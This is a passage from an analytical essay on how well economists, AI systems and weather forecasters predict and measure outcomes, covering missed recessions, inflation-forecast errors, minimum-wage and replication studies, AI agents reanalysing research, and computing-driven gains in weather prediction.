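Counting misses is a little unfair to forecasters. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a recession should still predict growth as the most likely outcome, and any forecaster will look too optimistic if we select only the years that turned out badly. A stronger criticism is that their first forecasts for recession years, made in April of the year before, were almost the same as their first forecasts for all years.

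Forecasters then cut their predictions in a series of small steps, which suggests that they were slow to use information they already had. They missed booms in the same way. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low.

Forecasts improved somewhat over time. In April of the recession year itself, private forecasters still missed 45 of the 70 recessions in the earlier part of the sample and 24 of the 83 in the later part. But the later part appears to include the worldwide slump of 2009, which was hard to overlook by that April. In April of the year before the recession, forecasters missed all 70 of the earlier recessions and 78 of the 83 later ones.

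The IMF's longer record is similar. The economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 it had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). He credited it with correctly forecasting recessions in Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru.

### Growth and inflation against simple rules

Recessions are the hardest test of economists' forecasts, so we can also check how accurate the forecasts are in ordinary years. One way is to compare them with a rule that requires no economics, such as assuming that inflation will stay where it is.

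*Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared US inflation forecasts with the simple assumption that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the last. Over the previous 15 years, neither the Fed's staff nor standard models based on unemployment had beaten that assumption. Experts have done better in other comparisons. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) cites a 2007 finding that surveys of forecasters predicted American inflation better than statistical models or financial markets did. Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that the Fed's staff had predicted inflation better than private forecasters. However, Coroneo also cites newer work that attributes this advantage to the Fed knowing its own plans for interest rates, which private forecasters had to guess.

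In *Has the Economy Become More Predictable?* (2009), Peter Tulip examined whether Fed staff's growth forecasts had improved over the decades. Errors had shrunk at short horizons but not clearly at longer ones. The economy had also become much steadier, and its fluctuations had shrunk more than the errors, so recent forecasts had little predictive power. Fed staff have also tended to expect too much growth in recessions and too little in expansions, according to *Systematic errors in growth expectations over the business cycle*.

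In a recent test, Coroneo compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts for 2014–2023 with two simple rules. One repeats the latest known inflation rate, and the other uses a short equation to extrapolate from past inflation. The table shows the average size of the errors in percentage points.

| Period and horizon | Bank of England | Latest inflation rate | Equation using past inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
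| 2014–18, one quarter ahead | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 2014–18, one year ahead | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 2014–18, three years ahead | 0.88 | 2.23 | 1.35 |
| 2019–23, one quarter ahead | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 2019–23, one year ahead | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 2019–23, three years ahead | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

One year ahead, the Bank's forecasts, which drew on all its models, staff and judgement, had errors 15–20% smaller than those of a short equation. The gain was larger one quarter ahead, where detailed knowledge of current prices helps, and disappeared at three years in the later half of the sample. With only 20 quarters in each half, many of these differences could be due to chance.

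Comparisons like this understate what a central bank knows, because good policy makes the economy harder to predict. Suppose a bank with a 2% target foresees inflation of 3% and raises interest rates by enough to remove the extra point. Inflation is then 2% plus whatever the bank couldn't foresee, and "always predict 2%" does as well as the bank's experts. Policy takes a year or more to work, so the experts keep their advantage at short horizons. This fits Tulip's results and some of Coroneo's. It doesn't excuse central banks' record of predicting recessions, which they would have wanted to prevent if they had seen them coming.

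### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

After British inflation rose to 11.1%, according to the Economics Observatory, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank's forecasts with those of its peers. The Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation one year ahead (root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to big misses) rose from 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 to 4.60 between mid-2021 and autumn 2023. In the later period, errors at other central banks ranged from 3.07 at the Bank of Canada to 5.01 at Sweden's Riksbank, and the error for private forecasters of British inflation was 4.67.

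Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable", given the pandemic, broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine. British gas prices rose by 520% between the start of 2021 and August 2022. His conclusion is fair as far as the shocks go, but he also found weaknesses in the Bank's forecasting. Its main model, COMPASS, assumed that people would always expect inflation to return to 2% in the long run, and it had no detailed energy sector. Staff were so busy producing the next forecast that they had little time to repair the models. Some errors came from the Bank's own rules. In February 2021, for example, they required it to ignore a widely expected extension of the furlough scheme, so it predicted too much unemployment.

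The Bank's one-year inflation errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of private forecasters. When errors are this similar, consulting more people hardly helps. If every pair of forecasters had errors correlated at ρ, the typical error of the average of n forecasts would be

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) × the typical error of one forecaster

If the correlation between forecasters' errors (ρ) is 0.97, averaging a thousand forecasters would reduce the error by only about 1.5%, compared with 97% if their errors were independent. Economists use different theories but still make the same mistakes, so adding forecasters who think like the existing ones would barely reduce the error.

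### Depression, crisis and pandemic

A doctor may know how to treat a heart attack without being able to predict one. The best evidence that economists have learned how to respond to slumps they can't predict comes from comparing how the American government handled three severe ones. The figures below are approximate and come from standard historical and official statistics.

| | 1929–33 | 2007–09 | 2020 |
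| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in output | 26% | 4% | 9% |
| Peak unemployment | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Money supply | Fell by a third | Grew | Grew by a quarter |
| Consumer prices | Fell by a quarter | Rose slightly | Rose slightly |
| Bank failures | 9,000 | Under 200 | 4 |
| Years for output to regain its peak | 7 | 3 | Just over 1 |

In the early 1930s, depositors who feared for their savings rushed to withdraw them, and even sound banks failed because they couldn't sell their loans fast enough. A central bank can stop this by lending to sound banks that run short of cash, a role known as lender of last resort. The Fed lent too little, and in October 1931 it raised interest rates in the middle of the slump to defend the dollar's link to gold. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the Fed had turned a recession into a depression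 by letting the money supply collapse.

Congress introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, which removes most savers' reason to join a bank run. Nine insured banks failed in 1934, compared with thousands in each of the worst years before. In 2008 the Fed was led by Bernanke, who was known for his research on the Depression. It cut interest rates almost to zero and lent on a huge scale. In March 2020 it did the same within weeks, while Congress sent money to households and firms.

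*A Tale of Two Depressions* (2009), written by Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke during the 2008 crisis, found that world industrial output fell about as fast in the first year of that crisis as it had after 1929, and that trade fell faster. The two paths separated soon afterwards. Since the early declines were so similar, better policy is a plausible explanation for the difference, rather than a bigger shock in 1929. But governments were also much larger in 2008, so taxes fell and benefits rose automatically, which didn't require a better understanding of the economy.

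The case for understanding seems strong here, but this example is weaker evidence about the return on research effort. Walter Bagehot, a British journalist, explained in 1873 that a central bank should lend freely in a panic. Most of the later progress was in working out why the Fed hadn't done so and building institutions that would. As with cholera and smoking, a few people did the essential research, and most of the 15-fold growth in the profession came afterwards.

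### Calm decades and continuing disagreement

Economists have a weaker claim to credit for the calm between the mid-1980s and 2007, when growth and inflation became much steadier. James Stock and Mark Watson's *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (2002) attributes 20–30% of the fall in the volatility of growth to better policy, a similar share to smaller shocks from productivity and commodity prices, and the remaining 40–60% to unidentified forms of good luck.

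Inflation targeting has a similar problem. Inflation fell after New Zealand adopted the first formal target in 1990 and other countries followed, but *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Ball and Sheridan, 2003) found that it also fell in rich countries without targets. Countries that adopted targets improved more, mainly because they had started with higher inflation. After allowing for this, the paper found that targeting made no clear difference. Countries without formal targets may have learned the same lessons about controlling inflation, so the result casts more doubt on formal targets than on the value of understanding in general.

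Even deposit insurance has drawbacks that economists still argue about. Savers who can't lose money have no reason to avoid reckless banks. In a study of 61 countries from 1980 to 1997, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that explicit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where regulation was weak.

Experts also disagree about basic mechanisms. Valerie Ramey concluded in a 2011 review that an extra dollar of temporary government spending probably raises output by between $0.80 and $1.50, but that the data were also consistent with $0.50 or $2. In June 2022, the former treasury secretary Lawrence Summers said that bringing down American inflation would take something like five years of unemployment above 5%. A year later inflation had fallen from 9% to 3%, with unemployment still below 4%. Economists who blamed supply shortages for the inflation had expected it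 to fall without a large rise in unemployment, though many of them had also expected it to fall much sooner.

The same thing happens with questions about the future. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff and skilled forecasters how AI would change the American economy. They also asked what would happen under fixed scenarios for the technology, which let them separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. The published estimates they review of AI's yearly boost to total factor productivity range from 0.07 to 1.3 percentage points, almost a 20-fold difference.

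### Why more effort has helped so little

One obstacle is the shortage of examples. The United States has had 12 recessions since 1948. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so halving them would take 48 recessions, or over 200 more years at the same rate. Other countries add fewer cases than it seems, because recessions often arrive together. If n countries have slumps correlated at ρ, they are worth about

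n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 countries would contain about as much information as three.

The economy also changes while economists study it. A model fitted to decades of stable prices can badly mispredict a surge in inflation, and Coroneo describes how hard it is to recognise such changes as they happen. Forecasters don't even know the economy's current state very well. The first official estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed American output shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8%, but statisticians later revised that figure to more than 8%.

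The third obstacle is peculiar to subjects that study people. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that people base their behaviour partly on what they expect the government to do, so patterns in past data can break down when policy changes. This is known as the Lucas critique. For example, suppose that

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment rate)

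and that prices have been stable for so long that everyone expects zero inflation. In the data, 3% unemployment always goes with 1% inflation, which looks like a good bargain. The government therefore holds unemployment at 3%. Inflation is 1% in the first year, but people then expect 1% and it rises to 2%, then 3%, and so on. More data from the stable period would only have made economists more confident in the wrong prediction.

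Better reasoning can help with some of this. Friedman and Edmund Phelps predicted in the late 1960s, mostly from theory, that trying to keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation would fail in roughly this way, and in the 1970s it did. Forecasters who revise too slowly could do better with the information they already have. Dovern and Huber (2015), in *Global Prediction of Recessions*, found that models linking many countries predicted recessions significantly better than models of one country at a time. AI could also do work that Bernanke found the Bank of England had neglected, such as testing models against past errors and adding missing sectors.

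Other gaps need new data. Friedman and Phelps could work out from theory that expectations would adjust, but the speed of adjustment has to be measured. Faster and more detailed records of payments, wages and orders would help forecasters see a downturn as it begins. Finding out how people respond to an untried policy requires trying it, preferably in a way that allows a fair comparison between those affected and others. But even excellent economic data would have given little warning of a new virus in 2019.

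### Language models as forecasters

AI language models can process far more news and research than any forecaster can read, so they might detect a turning point sooner. Testing this on past data is difficult because the models' training text usually includes the outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the St. Louis Fed used Google's PaLM model to forecast American inflation as if from various dates between 2019 and 2023. Its errors were smaller than those of professional forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. But the researchers described the exercise as in-sample, since the model was trained on text written during much of that period.

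Two papers from 2025 show how serious this problem is. *The Memorization Problem*, by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues, found that language models could recall the exact values of some economic statistics from before their training cutoff. Telling a model to ignore anything after a given date didn't stop it from using what it remembered. Removing names and dates from the text didn't work either, because the models were good at inferring them. *Total Recall?*, by Leland Crane and colleagues at the Fed, found that models remembered recent statistics well but mixed up first estimates with later revisions. On a typical past date, a model was likely to treat some figures as available before statisticians had published them.

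In a more elaborate test, *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Anne Hansen and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of real forecasters and the data available at the time, then asked it to answer as each person would. The forecasts resembled the human ones and were often more accurate at longer horizons. But even when given only the old data, the model may use later information from its training, so the result is convincing only for quarters after that training ended.

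Researchers can avoid the problem by training models only on text from before a given date, but these models are much smaller than the leading ones. The alternative is to collect forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. A model whose training text ends in December 2025 can't be fairly tested on year-ahead forecasts before 2027. Five years of quarterly forecasts were not enough to reliably distinguish the Bank of England's 15–20% lead over a short equation from luck, and confirming that an AI system had a similar lead over the Bank could take at least as long.

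## Measuring what economic policies do

Economists can't repeat a recession to test a different policy, but governments apply many policies to only some people or places, so economists can compare those with the rest. They have become much better at this since about 1990, and now have fairly trustworthy answers to some questions that earlier statistical work left open. Most of these questions are narrow, though, and many published answers are less reliable than they look.

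### From regressions to experiments

Until the 1980s, economists usually studied a policy with a regression, an equation that relates an outcome such as earnings to many possible influences at once. Suppose we want to know whether a job-training scheme raises pay, and we compare people who took the training with people who didn't. Then

difference in average pay = effect of the training + difference that would have existed anyway

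People who sign up for training may be more ambitious than average, or in more trouble. A regression can adjust for age and schooling, but not for traits that nobody recorded. Data on ten times as many people would measure the difference in outcomes between trainees and non-trainees more precisely, but wouldn't separate the effect of the training from the differences that already existed between the two groups.

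Robert LaLonde showed how much this mattered in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). An American training program had picked participants from its applicants by lottery. Comparing winners with losers showed that training raised men's yearly earnings by about $900. LaLonde then replaced the losers with people from national surveys and applied the standard regressions. Many of the new estimates were far from the experimental result, and some wrongly implied that training lowered earnings.

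A lottery makes the second term zero on average, because only chance decides who gets the training. Economists began to run more such trials and to look for natural experiments, in which a law, a border or a date of birth happens to divide similar people into two groups. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called this change the "credibility revolution" in 2010.

In the 1990s, regressions on survey data from Bangladesh suggested that small loans to poor households substantially reduced poverty, and economists argued over the same data for more than a decade. Six randomised trials in six countries, published together in 2015, then found that the loans had modest benefits but did not generally lift households out of poverty. More regressions on the Bangladeshi data would probably not have settled the argument.

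### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

A common way to analyse a natural experiment is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't. David Card and Alan Krueger made the method famous with *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994). New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise, and counted jobs in full-time equivalents:

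| Jobs per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

estimated effect = 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 jobs per restaurant

The change in New Jersey alone would be misleading, because the economy was weak and restaurants might have cut jobs anyway. The change in Pennsylvania provides an estimate of what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise. This comparison only works if employment in the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check that directly, although similar trends in earlier years make it more plausible.

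The result surprised economists because a 1982 review of older regressions by Charles Brown, Curtis Gilroy and Andrew Kohen had concluded that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces teenage employment by 1–3%. David Neumark and William Wascher collected payroll records from restaurants in the same two states and reported in 2000 that employment in New Jersey had fallen by about 4% relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger responded with government payroll data, which showed little or no effect on employment.

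More restaurants would have made these estimates more precise, but there was still only one border and one minimum wage increase. Anything else that affected New Jersey's restaurants in 1992 would be counted as an effect of that increase.

### What thirty years of studies narrowed

*The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), by Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, therefore studied 138 state-level increases between 1979 and 2016. When a minimum wage goes up, jobs that pay less than the new rate should disappear. About as many should appear at or just above the new rate if employers raise pay, and fewer if they dismiss people. Cengiz and colleagues found that jobs equal to 1.8% of total employment disappeared below the new minimum, and jobs equal to 2.1% appeared at or slightly above it. The affected workers' wages rose by about 7%, with no detectable loss of employment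 over five years.

Economists now often express such results as an own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage. Cengiz and colleagues estimate it at 0.41, with a standard error of 0.43, so the 95% range runs from about −0.4 to 1.3. That range is still wide, even though the study used most of the suitable minimum-wage increases that American states made in 37 years.

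Combining studies helps somewhat. Dube and Ben Zipperer reviewed 72 studies in *Own-Wage Elasticity* (2024) and found a median elasticity of −0.13, which means that if a group's wages rose by 10%, its employment would fall by 1.3% and its total pay would still rise by almost 9%. Neumark and Peter Shirley are more pessimistic in *Myth or Measurement* (2022). They found that nearly 80% of American papers had negative preferred estimates, and that the evidence of job losses was stronger for teenagers and less skilled workers. The two reviews' findings can both be true, because most estimates can be negative while the typical one is close to zero.

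Economists still disagree about hours of work and about high minimum wages. In April 2024, California raised the minimum for large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated in 2025 that employment in the sector fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country. Denis Sosinskiy and Michael Reich studied the same rise and found no loss of jobs. The dispute is now over whether a 25% rise in the minimum reduces employment by about 3% or not at all, and few economists would predict the mass dismissals that opponents of such laws once warned of.

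This seems like real progress, and it took more than 70 published studies. The first, a telephone survey by two economists, made people doubt a consensus and probably changed minds the most. The dozens that followed gradually narrowed the range of plausible answers.

### Low power and exaggerated effects

Economists have studied minimum wages far more than most subjects, so research on them may give too favourable an impression of economics as a whole. *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2017) surveyed more than 64,000 estimates from 159 areas of empirical economics. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%, but the median in this survey was 18% or less.

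Low power makes real effects easy to miss and published estimates too large. Suppose a policy raises employment by 1%, and a study's standard error is 0.96%, so its power is 18%. An estimate is conventionally significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9%. Any significant result in the right direction will therefore be at least 1.9 times the true effect, and on average about 2.4 times. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated estimates.

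In *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the true effects by averaging only the studies with adequate power. Compared with these averages, nearly 80% of reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, with a third inflated at least fourfold. The exact factors are uncertain, because large studies can be biased too, and small ones may have been done in places where the effect really is larger. But such low power makes substantial exaggeration hard to avoid.

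### Checking published papers

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 110 recent articles, 79 of them in economics. Independent teams could reproduce about 85% of the published results from the original data and code. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction (71% in economics). Changing how the outcome was measured had the largest effect, with only 45% of estimates holding up. The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, though many of these did not affect the conclusions.

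These figures are probably optimistic. All the articles came from leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and more experienced teams found less robustness.

The median reanalysed effect was 99% as large as the published one, which is compatible with the twofold exaggeration. If chance made an effect look twice as large in a particular sample, anyone who reanalyses that sample will also find it about twice as large. Only new data can reveal this kind of exaggeration. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 claims from these fields. The median replication had a power of over 99% to detect the original effect, but only 55% of the claims held up.

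### Many teams and one dataset

Researchers can test how much a result depends on who does the original analysis by giving many teams the same data and question. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, asked 146 teams to estimate how DACA affected full-time work. This American programme, which began in 2012, lets some people who arrived illegally as children work legally.

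Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. The table shows the interquartile range, the width of the band that contains the middle half of the answers.

| What the organisers fixed | Range of estimated effects, in percentage points | Range of sample sizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data source and question | 3.1 | 295,187 |
| Also the groups to compare | 4.0 | 29,144 |
| Also the cleaning of the data | 2.4 | About 0 |

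Telling every team which comparison groups to use didn't bring their estimates closer together, partly because some teams didn't follow the instructions. The estimates were closest when every team received data that the organisers had already cleaned, though the reduction in variance was not statistically significant. Readers rarely see this cleaning. Neither peer review nor the teams' experience detectably affected the estimates.

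In a larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues gave each of 100 published studies to at least five analysts. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found an effect of nearly the same size. Results were no more robust when samples were larger or when analysts rated themselves as more expert.

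Averaging across teams has the same limit as averaging forecasters whose errors are correlated, since it removes only the mistakes that differ between them. If every team's estimate is off by a common error b, plus its own independent error of typical size s, then

typical error of the average of n teams = √(b² + s²/n)

If b is 2 percentage points and s is 3, one team will typically be off by 3.6 points and the average of ten teams by 2.2. The average of a hundred teams would still be off by 2.02 points, and adding more teams could never bring the error below 2. Judging by the spread of the hundred teams' answers, their average would seem accurate to within 0.3 points, which is far more accurate than it would be.

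Different teams can easily make the same error. To qualify for DACA, people had to be under 31 in June 2012, so a natural comparison group is immigrants who were slightly older. If younger workers were recovering faster from the 2008 recession, every team that made this comparison would attribute some of that recovery to the programme. The teams also share any sampling error, because they all use the same sample.

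### Agreement as a measure of progress

If economists have learned something, we might expect them to agree more. J. R. Kearl and colleagues asked American economists whether they agreed with 30 propositions in *A Confusion of Economists?* (1979), and others have repeated many of the questions since. *Consensus among Economists 2020*, by Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra-Perez, found that agreement had increased on many of these questions, especially on using government spending and taxes to steady the economy and on reducing inequality.

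On minimum wages, by contrast, agreement among economists declined. In the first survey, 90% agreed, at least with provisos, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. The share fell to 79% in 1990 and about 74% in 2000. When the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists in 2013 whether a $9 federal minimum would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, about a third agreed, a third disagreed and most of the rest were uncertain.

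Economists were probably too confident about the minimum wage in 1979, and they came to agree less about it during the decades when the evidence improved most. If we measured understanding by agreement, this would count as a decline. Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a change in who becomes an economist or a shift in political values, which matter for questions about inequality. These surveys are useful for finding out what economists believe, but not for judging whether those beliefs are true.

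### AI as a research assistant and analyst

Checking the 110 articles took 347 researchers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for such checks. AI could reduce the labour enough to make these checks routine. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), AI agents had to reproduce social science results without the original code. The strongest models matched over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors exactly after rounding, but reproducing whole papers reliably was difficult for all of them.

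Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated a well-known many-team study from finance with 150 AI agents. The original took 343 researchers an estimated 27 years of combined work, while the agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents disagreed much as people do, mostly because of a few defensible choices, such as whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed how much they disagreed. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the disagreement a great deal, but largely because they imitated those reports.

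The agents also explored a narrower range of methods than the human teams, and each model consistently favored different ones. This suggests that copies of one model would share more errors than the same number of people, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence. All 150 agents ran on one of two Anthropic models, and a more varied group might do better.

Gao and Xiao then, instead of asking each agent for its best answer, had one agent list all the reasonable ways to analyse a published paper, a second reject the invalid ones and a third run the rest. They tried this on ten papers, for tens of dollars each. The direction of the effects mostly held up but statistical significance often didn't, and for two papers the main finding held in essentially none of the valid analyses. Five of the ten papers described a result as robust when their own data showed otherwise. These results depend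 on an AI agent's judgement of which analyses are valid, and economists may well disagree with some of its decisions. Still, this seems a better use of cheap analysis than averaging, because it shows readers which choices a conclusion depends on.

Because AI makes analyses easier to run, it also makes it easier to get a desired answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that giving AI agents different personas was enough to produce opposing conclusions from the same data. On a question about immigration that 42 human teams had studied, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams with different ideologies. Memorisation is also a problem, as it is when models forecast past inflation. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges that the training data probably included most of the papers it examines, and that there was no test to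 distinguish recall from independent analysis.

AI agents also write entire studies. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes Project APE, a system run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich that produces evaluations of public policies and has an AI judge compare them with papers from top journals. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* counted 651 papers written without human guidance. Since most policies never get a rigorous evaluation, even mediocre studies could be useful if readers knew how far to trust them. But the catalogue entry *Project APE* notes that the system's creators warn against basing policy on the papers, and that the AI judge may be biased. The judge also has no access to a policy's true effect, so it can only compare how convincing the papers seem.

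So far, AI has had only a modest visible effect on whom economists employ. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) examined the acknowledgements in 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American outlet for new economics papers. The share in which authors thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% afterwards. Part of the fall may be a return to normal after unusually high levels during the pandemic. Authors now mention using AI in about one paper in twenty. Outside the bureau's series on statistical methods, the decline wasn't concentrated where they reported using it. In that series, authors thanked an assistant in only 2 of 28 papers (7%) from 2026, compared with 29–52% a year before.

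Acknowledgements are an indirect measure, and papers appear long after the research is done, so the newest tools may not show up yet. How Wallsten produced the study is perhaps stronger evidence of what those tools can do. Anthropic's Claude retrieved the papers, coded the acknowledgements and drafted the text under his direction, and ChatGPT ran an independent replication.

### Where economists need new data

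More and better analysis can clearly fix some problems. It can find coding errors, show which results are fragile and apply improved methods to old papers. Around 2020, Andrew Goodman-Bacon and others discovered a flaw in a widely used version of difference-in-differences, largely by working through the algebra. Suppose a policy raises employment by a further percentage point each year it is in force, and state A adopts it in 2010 and state B in 2013. Both states gain a point between 2012 and 2013, so comparing B with A over that period makes the policy seem to have no effect. Researchers had been making such comparisons without realising it whenever places adopted a policy at different times. The discovery required no new data, and AI could plausibly find other flaws of the same kind.

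Low power is a different problem, because fixing it takes more data. Raising a study's power from 18% to 80% means shrinking its standard error by a factor of about 2.7, which takes roughly seven times as many independent observations. Some may already exist in tax records, court files and archives that nobody has had time to read, and AI could help collect them. *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research* argues that such sources would also let economists study institutions that were neglected during the credibility revolution because they didn't fit neatly into a dataset. The essay also predicts that judgement about which questions to ask will become more valuable as routine analysis gets cheaper.

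For other questions, the necessary data don't exist anywhere. Economists can't reliably learn from past increases in American minimum wages what a minimum wage of 90% of the typical wage would do, because no state has tried one. Governments can make such questions much easier to answer by introducing policies in a way that allows a fair comparison. When Mexico began paying poor mothers to keep their children in school in the late 1990s, it chose by lottery which of 506 villages would get the money first. By comparing the two groups of villages, economists found that the payments increased enrolment, and they could measure the effect with little more than simple averages.

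## Forecasting the weather and world events

Weather is a good case for measuring how much extra effort improves prediction. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, in thousands of places at once, while economists may wait years. Weather forecasters also have decades of records of their errors and of the computing power they used. Forecasts of elections, wars and company results have a shorter record, but researchers now regularly test AI systems against skilled people on the same questions.

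### A day per decade

A computer forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes. It starts from the estimated temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each box, uses the laws of physics to calculate how they will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015) that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

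The resources behind weather forecasts have grown much faster than their accuracy. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the computing power of NOAA, the American weather agency, rose nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. Observations also multiplied, and forecasters now draw on more than 10,000 weather stations, 7,000 ships, 3,000 specially equipped aircraft and over 200 satellites. The average error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

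Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a fall of about a third of a degree:

error ≈ constant − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing power)

At that rate, the fall of 2.8 degrees took about 8.5 tenfold increases in computing power, or roughly a 300-millionfold increase. The yearly gains stayed steady only because computing power grew exponentially. The formula can't hold forever, since another billionfold increase would bring the three-day error to zero. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012) drew a similar conclusion from German forecasts of air pressure patterns, and argued that the difficulty rises steeply with the length of the forecast.

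Forecasters used much of the extra computing power to make the boxes smaller. Halving the size of a box in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading global model, shrank the width of its boxes from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. By this rule, that takes about 13,000 times as much computation. Forecasters also run each model many times from slightly different starting points to see how much the results vary, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100.

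Differences in computing power account for 73–94% of the variation in NOAA's errors, depending on how far ahead the forecast is. This probably overstates the effect of computing alone. Satellites, better equations and better ways of combining observations arrived over the same decades, and their effects can't be separated using these data. The same problem arises with research effort and productivity in the whole economy. Thompson and colleagues reply that forecasters test directly whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they buy new machines. These tests are good evidence that more computing helps, but they don't show that it would have helped as much with the observations of 1972.

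### Cheaper forecasts from machine learning

Since about 2022, researchers have trained neural networks on about 40 years of past weather to predict the next few hours from the current state, instead of solving the equations of physics. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast afterwards takes much less than a physical model needs. ECMWF began running such a model, AIFS, alongside its physical one in February 2025. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate than the physical model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

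NOAA followed in December 2025 with an AI model that, according to the agency, needs 0.3% of the computing its physical model uses for a forecast. A second system, which produces a range of possible outcomes, needs 9% as much computing as its physical counterpart, and its forecasts stay useful for 18 to 24 hours longer. At the old rate of progress, that gain would have taken close to a decade. Some of it may be NOAA catching up with ECMWF, whose physical model was already better than NOAA's.

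These models only partly overturn the finding that steady gains need exponentially more computing. The past weather they learn from comes mostly from a physical model, which ECMWF used to fill in the gaps between old measurements, and most AI forecasts still start from a picture of today's atmosphere that a conventional system produces. The new models therefore depend on decades of earlier work, but they show that a better method can deliver in a few years what would otherwise have taken an enormous increase in computing.

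Neural networks also suit the way chips are still improving. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020) explains that individual arithmetic operations on a chip no longer get faster, but chips can do more of them in parallel, as neural networks require.

The AI models are weaker on events with few past examples. NOAA acknowledged that the first version of its model predicted the paths of tropical storms better than the physical model did, but their strength less accurately. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it badly underestimated such storms. It did better when they removed those storms from only one ocean, because it could apply what it had learned from the others.

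### Why chaos still sets a horizon

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, then

useful range = d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

If errors in a forecast double every 1.5 days, measuring the atmosphere ten times as accurately extends the forecast by 1.5 × log₂(10), or about five days, however accurate the measurements already are. A hundredfold improvement adds about ten days and a thousandfold improvement about fifteen. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts.

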